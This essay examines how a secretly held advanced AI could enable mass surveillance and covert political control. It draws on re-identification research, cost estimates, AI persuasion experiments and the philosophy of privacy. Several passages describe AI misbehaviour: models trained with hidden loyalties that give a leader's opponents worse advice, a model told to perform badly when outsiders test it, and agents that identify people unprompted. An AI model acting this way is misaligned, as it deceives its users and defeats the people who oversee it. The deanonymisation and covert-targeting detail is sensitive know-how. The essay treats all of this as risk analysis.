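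People are easier to identify when they write more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues separated 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a general film forum from their activity in five specialised ones, then tried to match the two sets using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

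These results probably overstate the method's success against people who are trying to hide. Somebody who links to their LinkedIn page isn't being careful, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would be lower for people who hide, but argue that precision should hold up, because a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an ordinary user. They also estimate that the LinkedIn method would still find about 27% of people among 100 million candidates at 90% precision, though this extrapolates from tests whose largest pool was about a thousandth of that size.

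*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found similar abilities in AI agents that were given very few ratings per customer from the Netflix data. The agents identified 79.2% of the customers, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In a separate test, the agents sometimes linked data to a person without being asked to identify anyone.

The most recent evidence shows that a model's ability to identify people from anonymised text depends greatly on who those people are. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) studied 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A model used those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed the obvious identifiers. They then tested fifteen combinations of current models and settings, and the best five named between 47% and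 48.3% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Software that masks the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that models had already identified, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after masking.

Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing personal details. They could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some correct guesses may have gone unverified, since only Anthropic has the answers. But most of the gap is probably because the 822 all had web pages about themselves, while many of the real interviewees may have had nothing online to match.

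The 3.4% is reassuring about what a private snoop with a search engine could do, but it is a poor guide to what the agency in case A could do, because the agency isn't limited to the public web. Tax records, phone locations and intercepted messages would give it data to match for almost everyone in the country.

### Searching a whole population

With a profile of everyone, the holder can search for people who fit a description without first suspecting anyone in particular. Just Security gives the examples of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset hold "unAmerican" views, or which are likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Older systems could answer only if somebody had already sorted the data into the relevant categories, and data brokers don't sell a category for likely rally organisers. A language model can read the profiles and sort people into whatever category the analyst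 asks about.

The holder could store an embedding of every profile, then answer each question by finding the few thousand profiles closest to a description and having a strong model read only those. Lermen and colleagues use this method to search for one person, but it would work as well for a type of person.

In the early 1970s, a report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned against such searches, as Salvaggio (2025) recounts in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*. The report used the term "dragnet behavior" for screening a whole population to find the few members with certain characteristics. It also warned that officials might combine scraps of information from different records into a dossier on anyone they chose, but noted that no existing system could do this. Salvaggio argues that this reassurance no longer holds.

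### Why readers used to be the limit

Guariglia told the subcommittee that many protections once depended on how much individual work it took to follow one person. Computers made it easy to collect and store records long before they made it easy to understand them. Stephenson, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says the limit used to be on collection and is now on analysis.

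Suppose each of the roughly 330 million people in the United States produces 10,000 tokens of text a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read, so this is about 7,500 words per person, or half an hour's reading. The government would need around 20 million people reading eight hours a day to read it all. East Germany's Stasi had an enormous staff, but far fewer people than that. Keyword searches helped, but they miss anyone who avoids the keyword and catch everyone who uses it innocently.

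For a model, the daily cost is

C = people × tokens per person × price per token

At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, this costs 330 million × 10,000 × $0.0000001 = $330,000 a day, or about $120 million a year. The yearly figure is three times the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The cost rises in proportion to the token price. Researchers have also measured the cost of investigating a person more thoroughly.

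| What the holder does for 330 million people | Cost per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 10,000 tokens per person every day | $0.10 per million tokens (assumed) | $120 million a year |
| Reads the same text with a dearer model | $1 per million tokens (assumed) | $1.2 billion a year |
| Tries once to name each person from anonymous posts, as Lermen and colleagues did | $1 to $4 per person | $330 million to $1.3 billion |
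| Builds one profile of each person, as Chen and colleagues did | Under $3 per person | Under $1 billion |

The first two totals cover only reading. The holder must also obtain the text, store it, have the model write down its conclusions, and compare today's records with last year's. Photographs and recordings take far more computing than text. The holder also has to pay the people who act on the results. But it doesn't need to use the best model on trivial text such as shopping lists. Lermen and colleagues had a cheap model pick the most likely match and used an expensive one only to check it.

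A project that owns its weights doesn't pay a market price, but it needs chips. To read 3.3 trillion tokens a day, it must read about 38 million a second. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a fairly small model that uses 30 billion weights at a time would perform about 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second. If an H100 manages 40% of its maximum speed, as in the earlier training example, the job takes about 6,000 of them. That is below the 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers can usually spot a site. A model ten times as large would need nearly 60,000, which would be hard to hide in a secret building, though a well-known AI company could easily hide them among its other chips.

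### How many innocent people it would flag

The holder could read everything and still draw wrong conclusions about people. Suppose the agency in case A screens the same 330 million people for likely violence, and its test wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 330,000 innocent people. If 3,300 people were planning violence and the test caught them all, they would make up only about 1% of those flagged.

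Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect in re-identification. Let π be the share of people who have a match to find. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share whom it matches to the wrong person. P is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)P)

When π is tiny, nearly everyone falls into the last term, so even a small P can produce far more false matches than correct ones. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That requires P to be at most about one in a million, but they estimated P from only 5,000 people without a match. A single false match among those 5,000 would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. The strictest setting must therefore have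 produced no false matches among them, which is good but doesn't show what would happen among 330 million people.

The holder could run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, and the second also had an error rate of one in 1,000, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 330,000 to 330. In practice, both tests would use the same records, and a record that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. For example, if a man lends his phone to his brother, its location records will make it look as if he went wherever his brother did.

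It would also help if models reliably marked their guesses as uncertain. Just Security doubts that they do, citing a study in which five language models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers were right. Wen and Li's more recent results are better. When they counted only the answers that a model marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest configurations with web search. But with one of Google's models, only 44% of the answers marked "High" were correct, compared with 97% of those marked "Very High". An operator would have to test each model to learn how far to trust its stated confidence, and for a question such as who might become violent, there are few known answers to test it on.

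Human checking is also a weak remedy. Just Security notes that analysts tend to trust a computer's output and may reasonably expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one.

A system that would be nearly useless for finding terrorists in a whole population could be very good at finding a reporter's source, because a narrow search includes far fewer innocent people who might be wrongly flagged. Suppose 200 officials had access to a document that reached a newspaper, and one of them leaked it. A test that always catches the leaker and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag an average of 0.2 innocent officials, so more than 80% of its flags would be correct.

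### Getting into private devices

Everything so far uses records that somebody else already holds. A phone contains far more, including photographs, notes, private messages and a microphone. To get into one without the owner's help, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, a mistake in the software that lets an outsider take control or copy data.

Finding vulnerabilities used to take rare skill. Guariglia testified that recent models, combined with software that lets them run programs and learn from the errors, have greatly reduced the skill required. Governments have a reason to keep vulnerabilities secret, because they can use them for surveillance. The US National Security Agency did this with one called EternalBlue, which criminals and hostile states later found and used.

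An attacker who finds a mistake in a phone's software still has to turn it into a working break-in, which on a fully updated phone means getting through several layers of protection. Doing this to millions of phones without anyone noticing would be much harder. Today's models are getting better at finding mistakes, which makes it plausible that a superhuman system could do it, but doesn't prove it.

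Guariglia argues that better tools make it less useful to hoard vulnerabilities. If AI makes them easy to find, several people will find the same one independently, and the software's maker will fix it. This argument is strong when everyone has similar tools, but weaker against a secret superhuman system, because its holder could find mistakes that the makers' own models miss. Such vulnerabilities might stay useful for years. Even after a maker fixes one, it remains usable on each device until the update is installed, and some devices never receive the update.

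Each break-in can also leave traces on the phone or the network, which a security researcher might use to work out how it was done. Buying data doesn't carry this risk, so the holder would have a reason to save its best methods for a few hundred people, such as reporters and opposition politicians, and rely on purchased records for everyone else. A superhuman system might remove its traces well enough that the holder wouldn't need to be so selective, but this is speculation.

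### Breaking encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A common type of key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, which gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possibilities. If a project had a million H100 chips and each could try 10^15 keys a second, trying them all would still take about 11 billion years. The real rate would be far lower, because trying one key takes many operations. Greater intelligence therefore wouldn't help a system that could only guess keys, even if it had a great many chips.

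To break encryption itself, an AI would need a mathematical shortcut. When two strangers' devices agree on a key over the internet, they rely on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but haven't proved to be. A superhuman mathematician might find a fast way to solve one. Models already produce new mathematics, as OpenAI's 722 papers suggest, so the idea isn't absurd. But there is no public evidence that any AI has broken a well-tested, widely used cipher, and a shortcut may not exist. A large quantum computer could break several current methods of agreeing on keys, which engineers are already replacing. It is also uncertain whether AI would bring such a computer much closer.

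If somebody did find a shortcut, an agency that had stored years of scrambled messages could go back and read the ones protected by the broken method.

There are easier ways to read an encrypted message than breaking the cipher. The message appears in plain text on both the sender's and the recipient's phones, so whoever controls either phone can read it. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a sound cipher into an app, and AI is already good at finding mistakes in programs. Encryption usually leaves some record of who contacted whom and when, and that record alone may be enough to identify a reporter's source.

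### What would stay hard to reach

Even a superhuman AI can't recover information that was never recorded. Two people who talk in a park with their phones at home leave little to analyse, and so does someone who writes by hand and pays in cash. Few people live like this, and doing it only sometimes can attract attention. If a dozen phones are turned off every Tuesday evening and turned back on two hours later, the AI's holder could reasonably guess that their owners are meeting, but wouldn't know what they said.

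Some facts also remain uncertain because people in different situations can leave the same records. A woman who buys a book about cancer and a headscarf may be ill, or she may be shopping for her sister. A better model could use more evidence, such as hospital visits, but if the sisters go to the hospital together, the records may fit both explanations equally well. The holder could find out by listening through her phone, but for most of the population it would have to accept a probability.

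Predicting what people will do is harder still. The agency in case A uses its system to predict which protest groups will grow, but that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a police shooting or a week of rain. Whether the engineer in case B talks to a reporter also depends partly on future events, and if she hasn't made up her mind, her messages can't contain the decision. If the system gives her a 30% chance of talking and its estimates are perfectly calibrated, about seven of every ten people with that score will never talk.

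## How could people lose freedom without noticing?

People could lose freedom without noticing if whoever controlled a secret AI system acted on them only through events that have ordinary explanations, such as tax audits, refused permits and dropped news stories. These happen every day without any plot, but somebody who knew enough about everyone could choose whom they happen to. The people affected would not see that they had been chosen.

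Secret superhuman AI is better suited to targeting a few hundred people than a whole population. It can't frighten people who don't know it exists, and every use leaves a trace that somebody might follow. But those few hundred people can include most of the judges, editors and organisers that everyone else's freedom depends on.

### Enforcing the law against chosen people

Most adults have broken some rule about tax, licensing, benefits or immigration, and a thorough search of their records would often prove it, but usually nobody searches. The system in case A has already read the records, so the agency can start with a person it dislikes and look for an offence. The charge may be true. If a court asks whether the defendant underpaid his tax, it will find that he did, but it won't hear about the thousands of others who underpaid by as much and never received a letter.

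In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own views, imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the IRS, the American tax agency. The agency's leaders then use them to investigate political enemies on a large scale. Each agent might be trained to refuse an openly political audit, but it gets one file at a time, and nothing in the file shows why that person was chosen. A human auditor who reads the news may realise that everyone on her list has criticised the president, whereas the agent starts each task afresh without that context. The agency could fix this by having another model look for patterns across all the files, but the leaders choosing the names would have to order that check.

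Prosecutors normally have to explain in court how they found their evidence, which makes secret evidence hard for the agency to use. Investigators can get round this by discovering the same fact again in a way they are willing to describe, which American lawyers call parallel construction. Suppose the secret system works out from intercepted messages that a protest organiser will be driving on Friday with illegal drugs in his car. Somebody tells a patrol to watch a certain road, an officer stops him for speeding, and a search turns up the drugs. The police report begins with the speeding. The organiser's lawyer can argue that the stop was unlawful, but she can't challenge a system she has never heard of. The officer doesn't know about the system either, so fewer people need to be in on the secret. A better AI would help by finding the most innocent-looking way to rediscover what the agency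 already knows.

### Leverage over officials, judges and journalists

Blackmailing an official with a secret risks exposure, because the victim learns that somebody has the information and may go to the police. The holder can often get the same result without a threat. In case B, the executives know that a regulator has debts, but they never need to mention them. A friendly firm offers her a job at twice her salary, and she leaves before an important decision. If her nine-member commission would have voted five to four against the company with her in the majority, it is now tied. Taking the job was a sensible choice, and she has no idea that anybody arranged the offer.

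Judges are harder to influence, but the holder of a secret AI can choose among them. A model that had read every judgment in the country could predict which judge would favour the government and which arguments would persuade him. Lawyers already make such guesses, and nobody objects, but it is unfair for one side to make far better guesses than the other and to base them on private information that no lawyer should have, such as a judge's messages to his wife about a pending case.

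The holder's best way to keep a story from journalists would be to reach the source first. The engineer in case B is about to talk to a reporter. The company could promote her to a post she has always wanted, in a department where nobody knows about the secret model. If she changes her mind, the reporter and the readers never learn that there was a story.

All of this is inference. Political fixers have long worked in the same way, and nobody has measured how much a superhuman model would add. It would at least be able to study every official in a country, which no fixer has time to do. Forethought's report expects advanced AI to help with political strategy and with finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power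 usually have to manoeuvre against courts and rivals for a long time. In Venezuela, the future autocrat spent time in jail. Exclusive access to an excellent strategist would help a lot in such a struggle.

### Stopping a protest before it starts

Most people will join a protest only if enough others have already joined, so protests are fragile at the beginning. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in the 1970s with an example of 100 people in a square. One will start protesting alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. Everyone ends up protesting. But if somebody who needs two companions replaces the person who needs one, the first person protests alone, and an observer concludes that the town is content.

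A holder who knew how many others each person needed before joining could therefore stop this protest by making one of them work that day. Real crowds are harder to stop this way, because several people are usually ready to join second. Even a very good model can't reliably predict which groups will grow, so the holder would have to interfere with many that would have failed anyway. The methods could be as ordinary as a double-booked hall, a slow permit, or an account suspended for a real but trivial breach of a platform's rules.

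The best evidence that AI can reduce protest comes from China, where the government uses it fairly openly. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. The purchase records came from a finance ministry database of almost three million contracts. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a common unit for how much a quantity varies), police purchases of facial recognition there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

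That makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the most restless places also buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather. Certain conditions make unrest more likely on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China, and no police department controls them. The researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In their basic model, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest is about

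0.92 − 0.23 × s

where s is the number of standard deviations by which the police's stock of AI exceeds the average. At s = 1, the effect falls from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues say it falls by half where the police have bought cameras to match, though their own coefficients imply a drop of about 60%. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference. Nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which makes it less likely that the places with AI were simply better governed. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. It narrowly misses the usual 5% test of statistical significance in the basic model and passes once the researchers control for population.

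These figures don't carry over directly to a hidden system. Beraja and colleagues mention that the technology might help police identify new faces in a protest, help them track suspicious people in daily life, and deter others from taking part, but they don't separate these three effects. A secret system could do the first two, perhaps much better than Chinese police could in 2020, but it would lose the deterrence. If deterrence accounted for most of the effect in China, an equally capable secret system would achieve little. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

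### Changing what people believe

A holder could also try to change people's opinions rather than their circumstances. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

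| Who did the persuading | Number of persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 points |

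The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still persuaded more people. Among those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans.

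The models seem to have won by writing more, and faster. An average AI reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the participants could hardly tell which were which.

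In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this.

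The experiments also don't show what happens when a persuader has a secret file on the person. The models' strategy was to supply a lot of information. Someone with such a file could instead pick the one argument that a particular man finds hard to resist, and make it just after he has lost his job. This would probably work better, but the study doesn't estimate how much better. The study doesn't show that a superhuman model would be a far better persuader than a good debater either, because current models needed their extra speed to win.

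A hidden persuader also needs an audience. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. The agency in case A would struggle to get that much attention from people who had no reason to talk to it. The company in case B already has that attention, because people come to its public model with questions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The company could make its public model slightly favour the company's view whenever somebody asks about AI regulation.

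Researchers could detect a bias in an AI's answers to everyone by asking the same questions from many accounts, but they would probably miss one that appeared only in conversations with a few thousand legislators, officials and their staff. A lasting shift of two points on a hundred-point opinion scale is too small for anyone to notice in themselves, though it could matter in a close decision.

People can disagree about whether persuasion takes away anyone's freedom. A woman who changes her mind because of true information has learned something, even if a company wanted her to learn it. The loss is clearer when the AI's holder chooses claims for their effect, whether true or false, and hides its stake in the answer, so she doesn't discount them as she would if they came from a company lobbyist.

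### Replacing the people who would have objected

Every method so far needs people to carry it out, and people sometimes refuse. Barak argues that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to watch and control their citizens. East Germany's Stasi had full-time officers, and about one percent of the population also informed for it. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its staff loyal. AI could give whoever controls its training or instructions a bureaucracy that never leaks, blows the whistle or disobeys an illegal order.

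Barak adds that governments already have police and prisons, so they don't need robots or other new hardware. He also thinks they don't need an AI as intelligent as a Nobel laureate, because current models can already do much of a tax agency's work, or nearly can. If he is right, models that anybody can buy would be enough to cause this particular harm.

Similarly, Davidson says in his AXRP interview that a leader who wants more power usually needs many people to cooperate, and so needs a justification they can accept. AI staff would follow instructions with fewer qualms. He also mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied. A government in that position might use sufficiently capable AI to replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

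There is a little evidence that AI already replaces some security staff. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. The departments apparently needed fewer officers on patrol but still needed people to work with the software's results.

Human staff are a stronger safeguard against a secret operation than against an open police state. The Stasi found plenty of people willing to work for it, and an open police state can tolerate some refusals, but a single clerk who leaks the files can end a secret operation. Someone who secretly controls a superhuman AI therefore gains more from replacing human staff with it than a dictator would.

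A secret holder of superhuman AI doesn't need to replace a whole civil service, which would also be difficult to do quietly because unions would protest and the change would show up in the budget. In the tax example, perhaps a dozen people choose which cases to open, and only they see the whole list. An agency could give that task to a model and leave thousands of human auditors at their desks, each handling a few files that look normal.

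AI staff could make abuse easier to prove, because an operator can keep a record of every instruction. But the records help only if someone outside the holder's control can read them. Barak notes that AI can multiply oversight as well as surveillance. He thinks abuse is much harder to detect in classified work, and gives the example of the National Security Agency's overreach, which the public might never have heard about without Snowden.

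### Which of Forethought's risk factors need secrecy

Forethought's three risk factors for a coup (a loyal AI workforce, secret loyalties and exclusive access) would also help someone who never intended to stage one.

A leader can create a loyal AI workforce openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead and the courts permit it. Such a workforce could also arise without anyone planning it. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow every legal instruction because its managers think extra ethical constraints would slow the work. In both examples, outsiders or staff can see that the AI systems are loyal, but the leader can still hide what he tells them to do.

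A publicly known AI system could have a secret loyalty. Forethought imagines a chief executive who tells the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, until a version with the hidden loyalty is at work in government offices or the armed forces. Long before any coup, such a system could give his opponents slightly worse advice than it gives his friends. Forethought concedes that the scheme would be very difficult today. Training a model to deceive its users takes a lot of technical work, many employees would see that work, and the resulting deception is crude and easy to discover. The risk depends on AI taking over the research and on hidden loyalties becoming harder to find, though better testing might keep them detectable.

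A government could have exclusive access to an AI capability without keeping it secret, for example by openly reserving its best model for a few generals. But secrecy makes the advantage last longer, because rivals who know a capability is possible will try to build it, and a legislature that knows about it may demand access. In April 2025, Forethought pointed out that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of their internal models. A leader could also hide a loyal model's capabilities by telling it to do badly when outsiders test it.

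The risk factors reinforce one another. Somebody with exclusive access to the best AI researchers can give a model secret loyalties that auditors with weaker tools won't find. A secretly loyal model that works well for one person and badly for everyone else also gives that person exclusive access, even if the whole country uses it. But exclusive access alone could be enough to cause the quiet loss of freedom in cases A and B. The agency can already order audits and the company can hire people, so neither has to plant a hidden loyalty in anyone else's systems.

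### Secret power can't frighten people

A secret police force that everyone fears rarely has to act to get obedience, because people stay away from a protest if they think somebody might be watching. A secret AI system can't deter people who have never heard of it, so its holder has to act against each person separately.

This is the main reason to be careful with comparisons to the Stasi. East Germans knew that it existed and had informers, although they seldom knew who the informers were. *The long-term costs of government surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between Stasi regions. Such counties could be similar in most ways but have different numbers of spies, because each regional office ran its own operations and recruited informers at its own rate. The paper finds that people in the more heavily spied-on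 counties trusted each other and their institutions less, even after German reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment, and were less likely to be self-employed. According to IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, an earlier version of the research estimated that electoral turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

A hidden AI wouldn't necessarily do the same damage. Stasi informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, and after 1989 people could find out who had betrayed them. An AI that reads phone records can spy on people without recruiting anyone they know. The study compares places with more and fewer informers, so it can't show what happens when nobody suspects anything. It is better evidence of what a country might suffer after a secret system was exposed, when people wondered whether it had been behind their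 past audits and lost jobs.

The Stasi also used methods much closer to case A. In its later years, it often quietly ruined a dissident's career and friendships instead of arresting him, a practice it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. It could have relied on open force, which suggests that hidden coercion can be worth the effort. Officers had to plan each operation, but an AI could take over that kind of work.

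Power over a whole country seems to require publicity. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, says in the AXRP interview that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that all the other soldiers already support it. Each soldier wants to be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Plotters with a tenth of the army can succeed if nobody contradicts them. Someone who secretly holds a superhuman AI can't create such a belief among soldiers without coming into the open.

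The holder could try to get some deterrence from rumours of a system that nobody can prove exists. But rumours also encourage reporters and legislators to investigate.

### Every use is a chance to get caught

Because the holder must act separately against each target, the risk of discovery grows with the number of targets, just as the risk of a leak grows with the number of insiders. If outsiders have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of tracing each action back to the system, the chance of discovery is about 10% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000, and 99% after 5,000. Nobody knows the real chance per action, and a superhuman planner might make it much smaller. But unless it is zero, a holder who wants to stay hidden has to limit how many actions it takes.

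Outsiders could also notice a pattern without tracing any single case. Suppose a tax agency normally audits one person in 200 each year, and a country has 1,000 well-known protest organisers. At that rate, it would audit about five of them a year. If it audits ten, that could still be chance, which would produce ten or more about 3% of the time. If it audits thirty, the probability that chance would produce so many is less than one in a trillion. The agency in case A could therefore hide a few extra audits from anyone who was counting, but not dozens.

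In practice, hardly anyone counts these cases, because tax agencies keep audits confidential and organisers don't usually discuss their tax affairs with each other. The agency could also vary its methods, so that one organiser gets an audit, another loses a grant and a third can't renew her visa, and no single rate looks unusual. It could audit some of its own supporters to hide the pattern, although each extra audit takes time and annoys a supporter.

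These limits matter less if the targets are well chosen. If the agency stops twenty people who would have organised a movement, a million others lose the chance to join it. Nobody has punished or threatened them, and they have no reason to think anything is missing.

### Capability and power

Some critics think arguments like these move too quickly from what an AI can do to what it can make happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they treat as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that a system, however capable, gets power only if people give it access to things that matter, and that society can control that step. They mainly address the fear that AI systems will escape human control, but their distinction applies here too, because even a perfect plan for discrediting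 a judge has no effect until someone with money, authority or access carries it out.

The holder already has some of these things. The agency in case A can intercept messages and get people audited. It used to lack a staff that would never object and the time to find the right targets, and AI would supply both. Forethought worries mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies because they already have power and can use AI to get more.

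The objection is more convincing against the company in case B. It can't arrest anyone or open a tax investigation, so it has to hire, buy, persuade or break in, and other people can resist each of these. Even with a model that is brilliant at strategy, the executives may still lack the votes they need. Their strongest asset is probably the public model, which lets them read customers' private thoughts and respond to them.

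Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results count somewhat against that, because Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to give money away. But participants could give at most £1, so giving hardly went against their interests. They had also agreed to sit through the conversation, and even an AI this persuasive would get nothing from someone who ended it.

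## Does surveillance harm people who never find out?

Surveillance can harm people who never find out about it, most clearly when somebody uses the results against them. An embezzler who empties a man's pension harms him even if the man dies before checking the balance. Similarly, the tax audit harms the protest organiser in case A whether or not he knows why the agency chose him. It is less clear whether surveillance harms everyone else in the country, whose messages the system also reads but whom the agency leaves alone.

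The argument that these people suffer no harm has three premises:

1. People lose privacy only when another person learns something about them.
2. People lose freedom only when somebody interferes with their choices.
3. People change their own behaviour only when they know or suspect that somebody is watching.

Surveillance may harm people who never find out about it, even if a machine does the reading and nobody interferes with them. It's largely true that people don't change their behaviour in response to surveillance they don't know about. But the idea that only a human reader can invade privacy made more sense when computers could only match words, and whether people can lose freedom without interference depends on what freedom is. Surveillance probably also harms people in ways other than these.

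### When only a machine reads the messages

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended the premise about privacy in a 2005 newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Intelligence agencies gathered too much data for people to read, so computers first searched it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might be useful. Posner thought this search protected privacy because it kept intelligence officers from reading most private data, and a computer is not sentient.

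Philosophers have two main accounts of what it takes to lose privacy. On the control account, you lose it as soon as you lose control over your information, even if nobody looks. On the access account, you lose it only when somebody accesses the information. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with the example of a man who leaves his diary in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut and made sure nobody else read it. The man had no control over the diary while it was gone, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy.

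The philosopher Julie Inness, who defends the control account, objects that the access account treats real violations as mere threats. In her example, a woman hides under her bed from a peeping Tom. He never sees her, but Inness thinks he has invaded her privacy by making her hide. Macnish replies that the man does violate a private space by looking into her bedroom, but that making her hide is a separate wrong. Inness's example is also little help with secret surveillance, because people who don't know about the watcher don't hide.

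Macnish thinks the two accounts explain much of the disagreement over the US National Security Agency's bulk collection, which Snowden exposed in 2013. Officials said that storing messages unread invaded nobody's privacy, while critics said it invaded privacy on a vast scale. Macnish agrees with the officials that it doesn't invade privacy, but thinks it can still do harm. The stranger in the coffee shop could demand £100,000 to keep quiet about a diary she only pretends to have read. Her victim would have lost no privacy, but he would be worse off than if she had read every page and said nothing.

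That kind of harm depends on the victim's fear, so it can't arise while surveillance stays secret. Macnish's other argument is about risk, and it applies even if the victim never learns of the surveillance. While you have your own diary, you decide whether to reveal it, and you get any benefit and suffer any harm that results. Once somebody else has it, they make that decision and get the benefit, but you still suffer the harm. People in that position tend to take too many risks, as bankers did with other people's money before the crash of 2008. An agency that stores a country's messages is in the same position, so it makes people more vulnerable even if they feel safe.

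Macnish assumes that a human reads the data. In his last paragraph, he acknowledges that if access by an automated system also counts, the agencies violated the privacy of everyone whose data their computers searched. The table shows how much depends on whether automated access counts.

| What an agency has done with your message | Control account | Access account, human readers only | Access account, machines included |
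|---|---|---|---|
| Stored it unread | Privacy lost | Privacy kept | Privacy kept |
| Had a computer search it for keywords | Privacy lost | Privacy kept | Privacy lost |
| Had a model read it and add to your profile | Privacy lost | Privacy kept | Privacy lost |
| Had an official read the profile | Privacy lost | Privacy lost | Privacy lost |

Sentience is a poor test of whether a machine's reading invades privacy. A sentient guard who knows no Hungarian can leaf through a Hungarian diary and learn nothing about its owner, while a program that feels nothing can understand the diary well enough to report that the owner is planning a strike. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because a smarter human or machine learns more about us, including subtler things.

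Posner's position was plausible in 2005 partly because computers then could do little with a message except pass it to an officer. If no officer read your messages, they were unlikely to cause you trouble. The system in case A can read a message, work out that the writer may be a newspaper's source, and put her on a list for audit. The official who approves the list may see only a name, so the writer can be audited because of a message that no person has read.

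Even if the system takes no action, an official can ask it whether a particular woman is ill and get an answer in seconds, so the agency seems to have access to this fact even before he asks. A company knows what is in its customer database even if no employee has read all of it, and an agency can know things through its machines in the same way.

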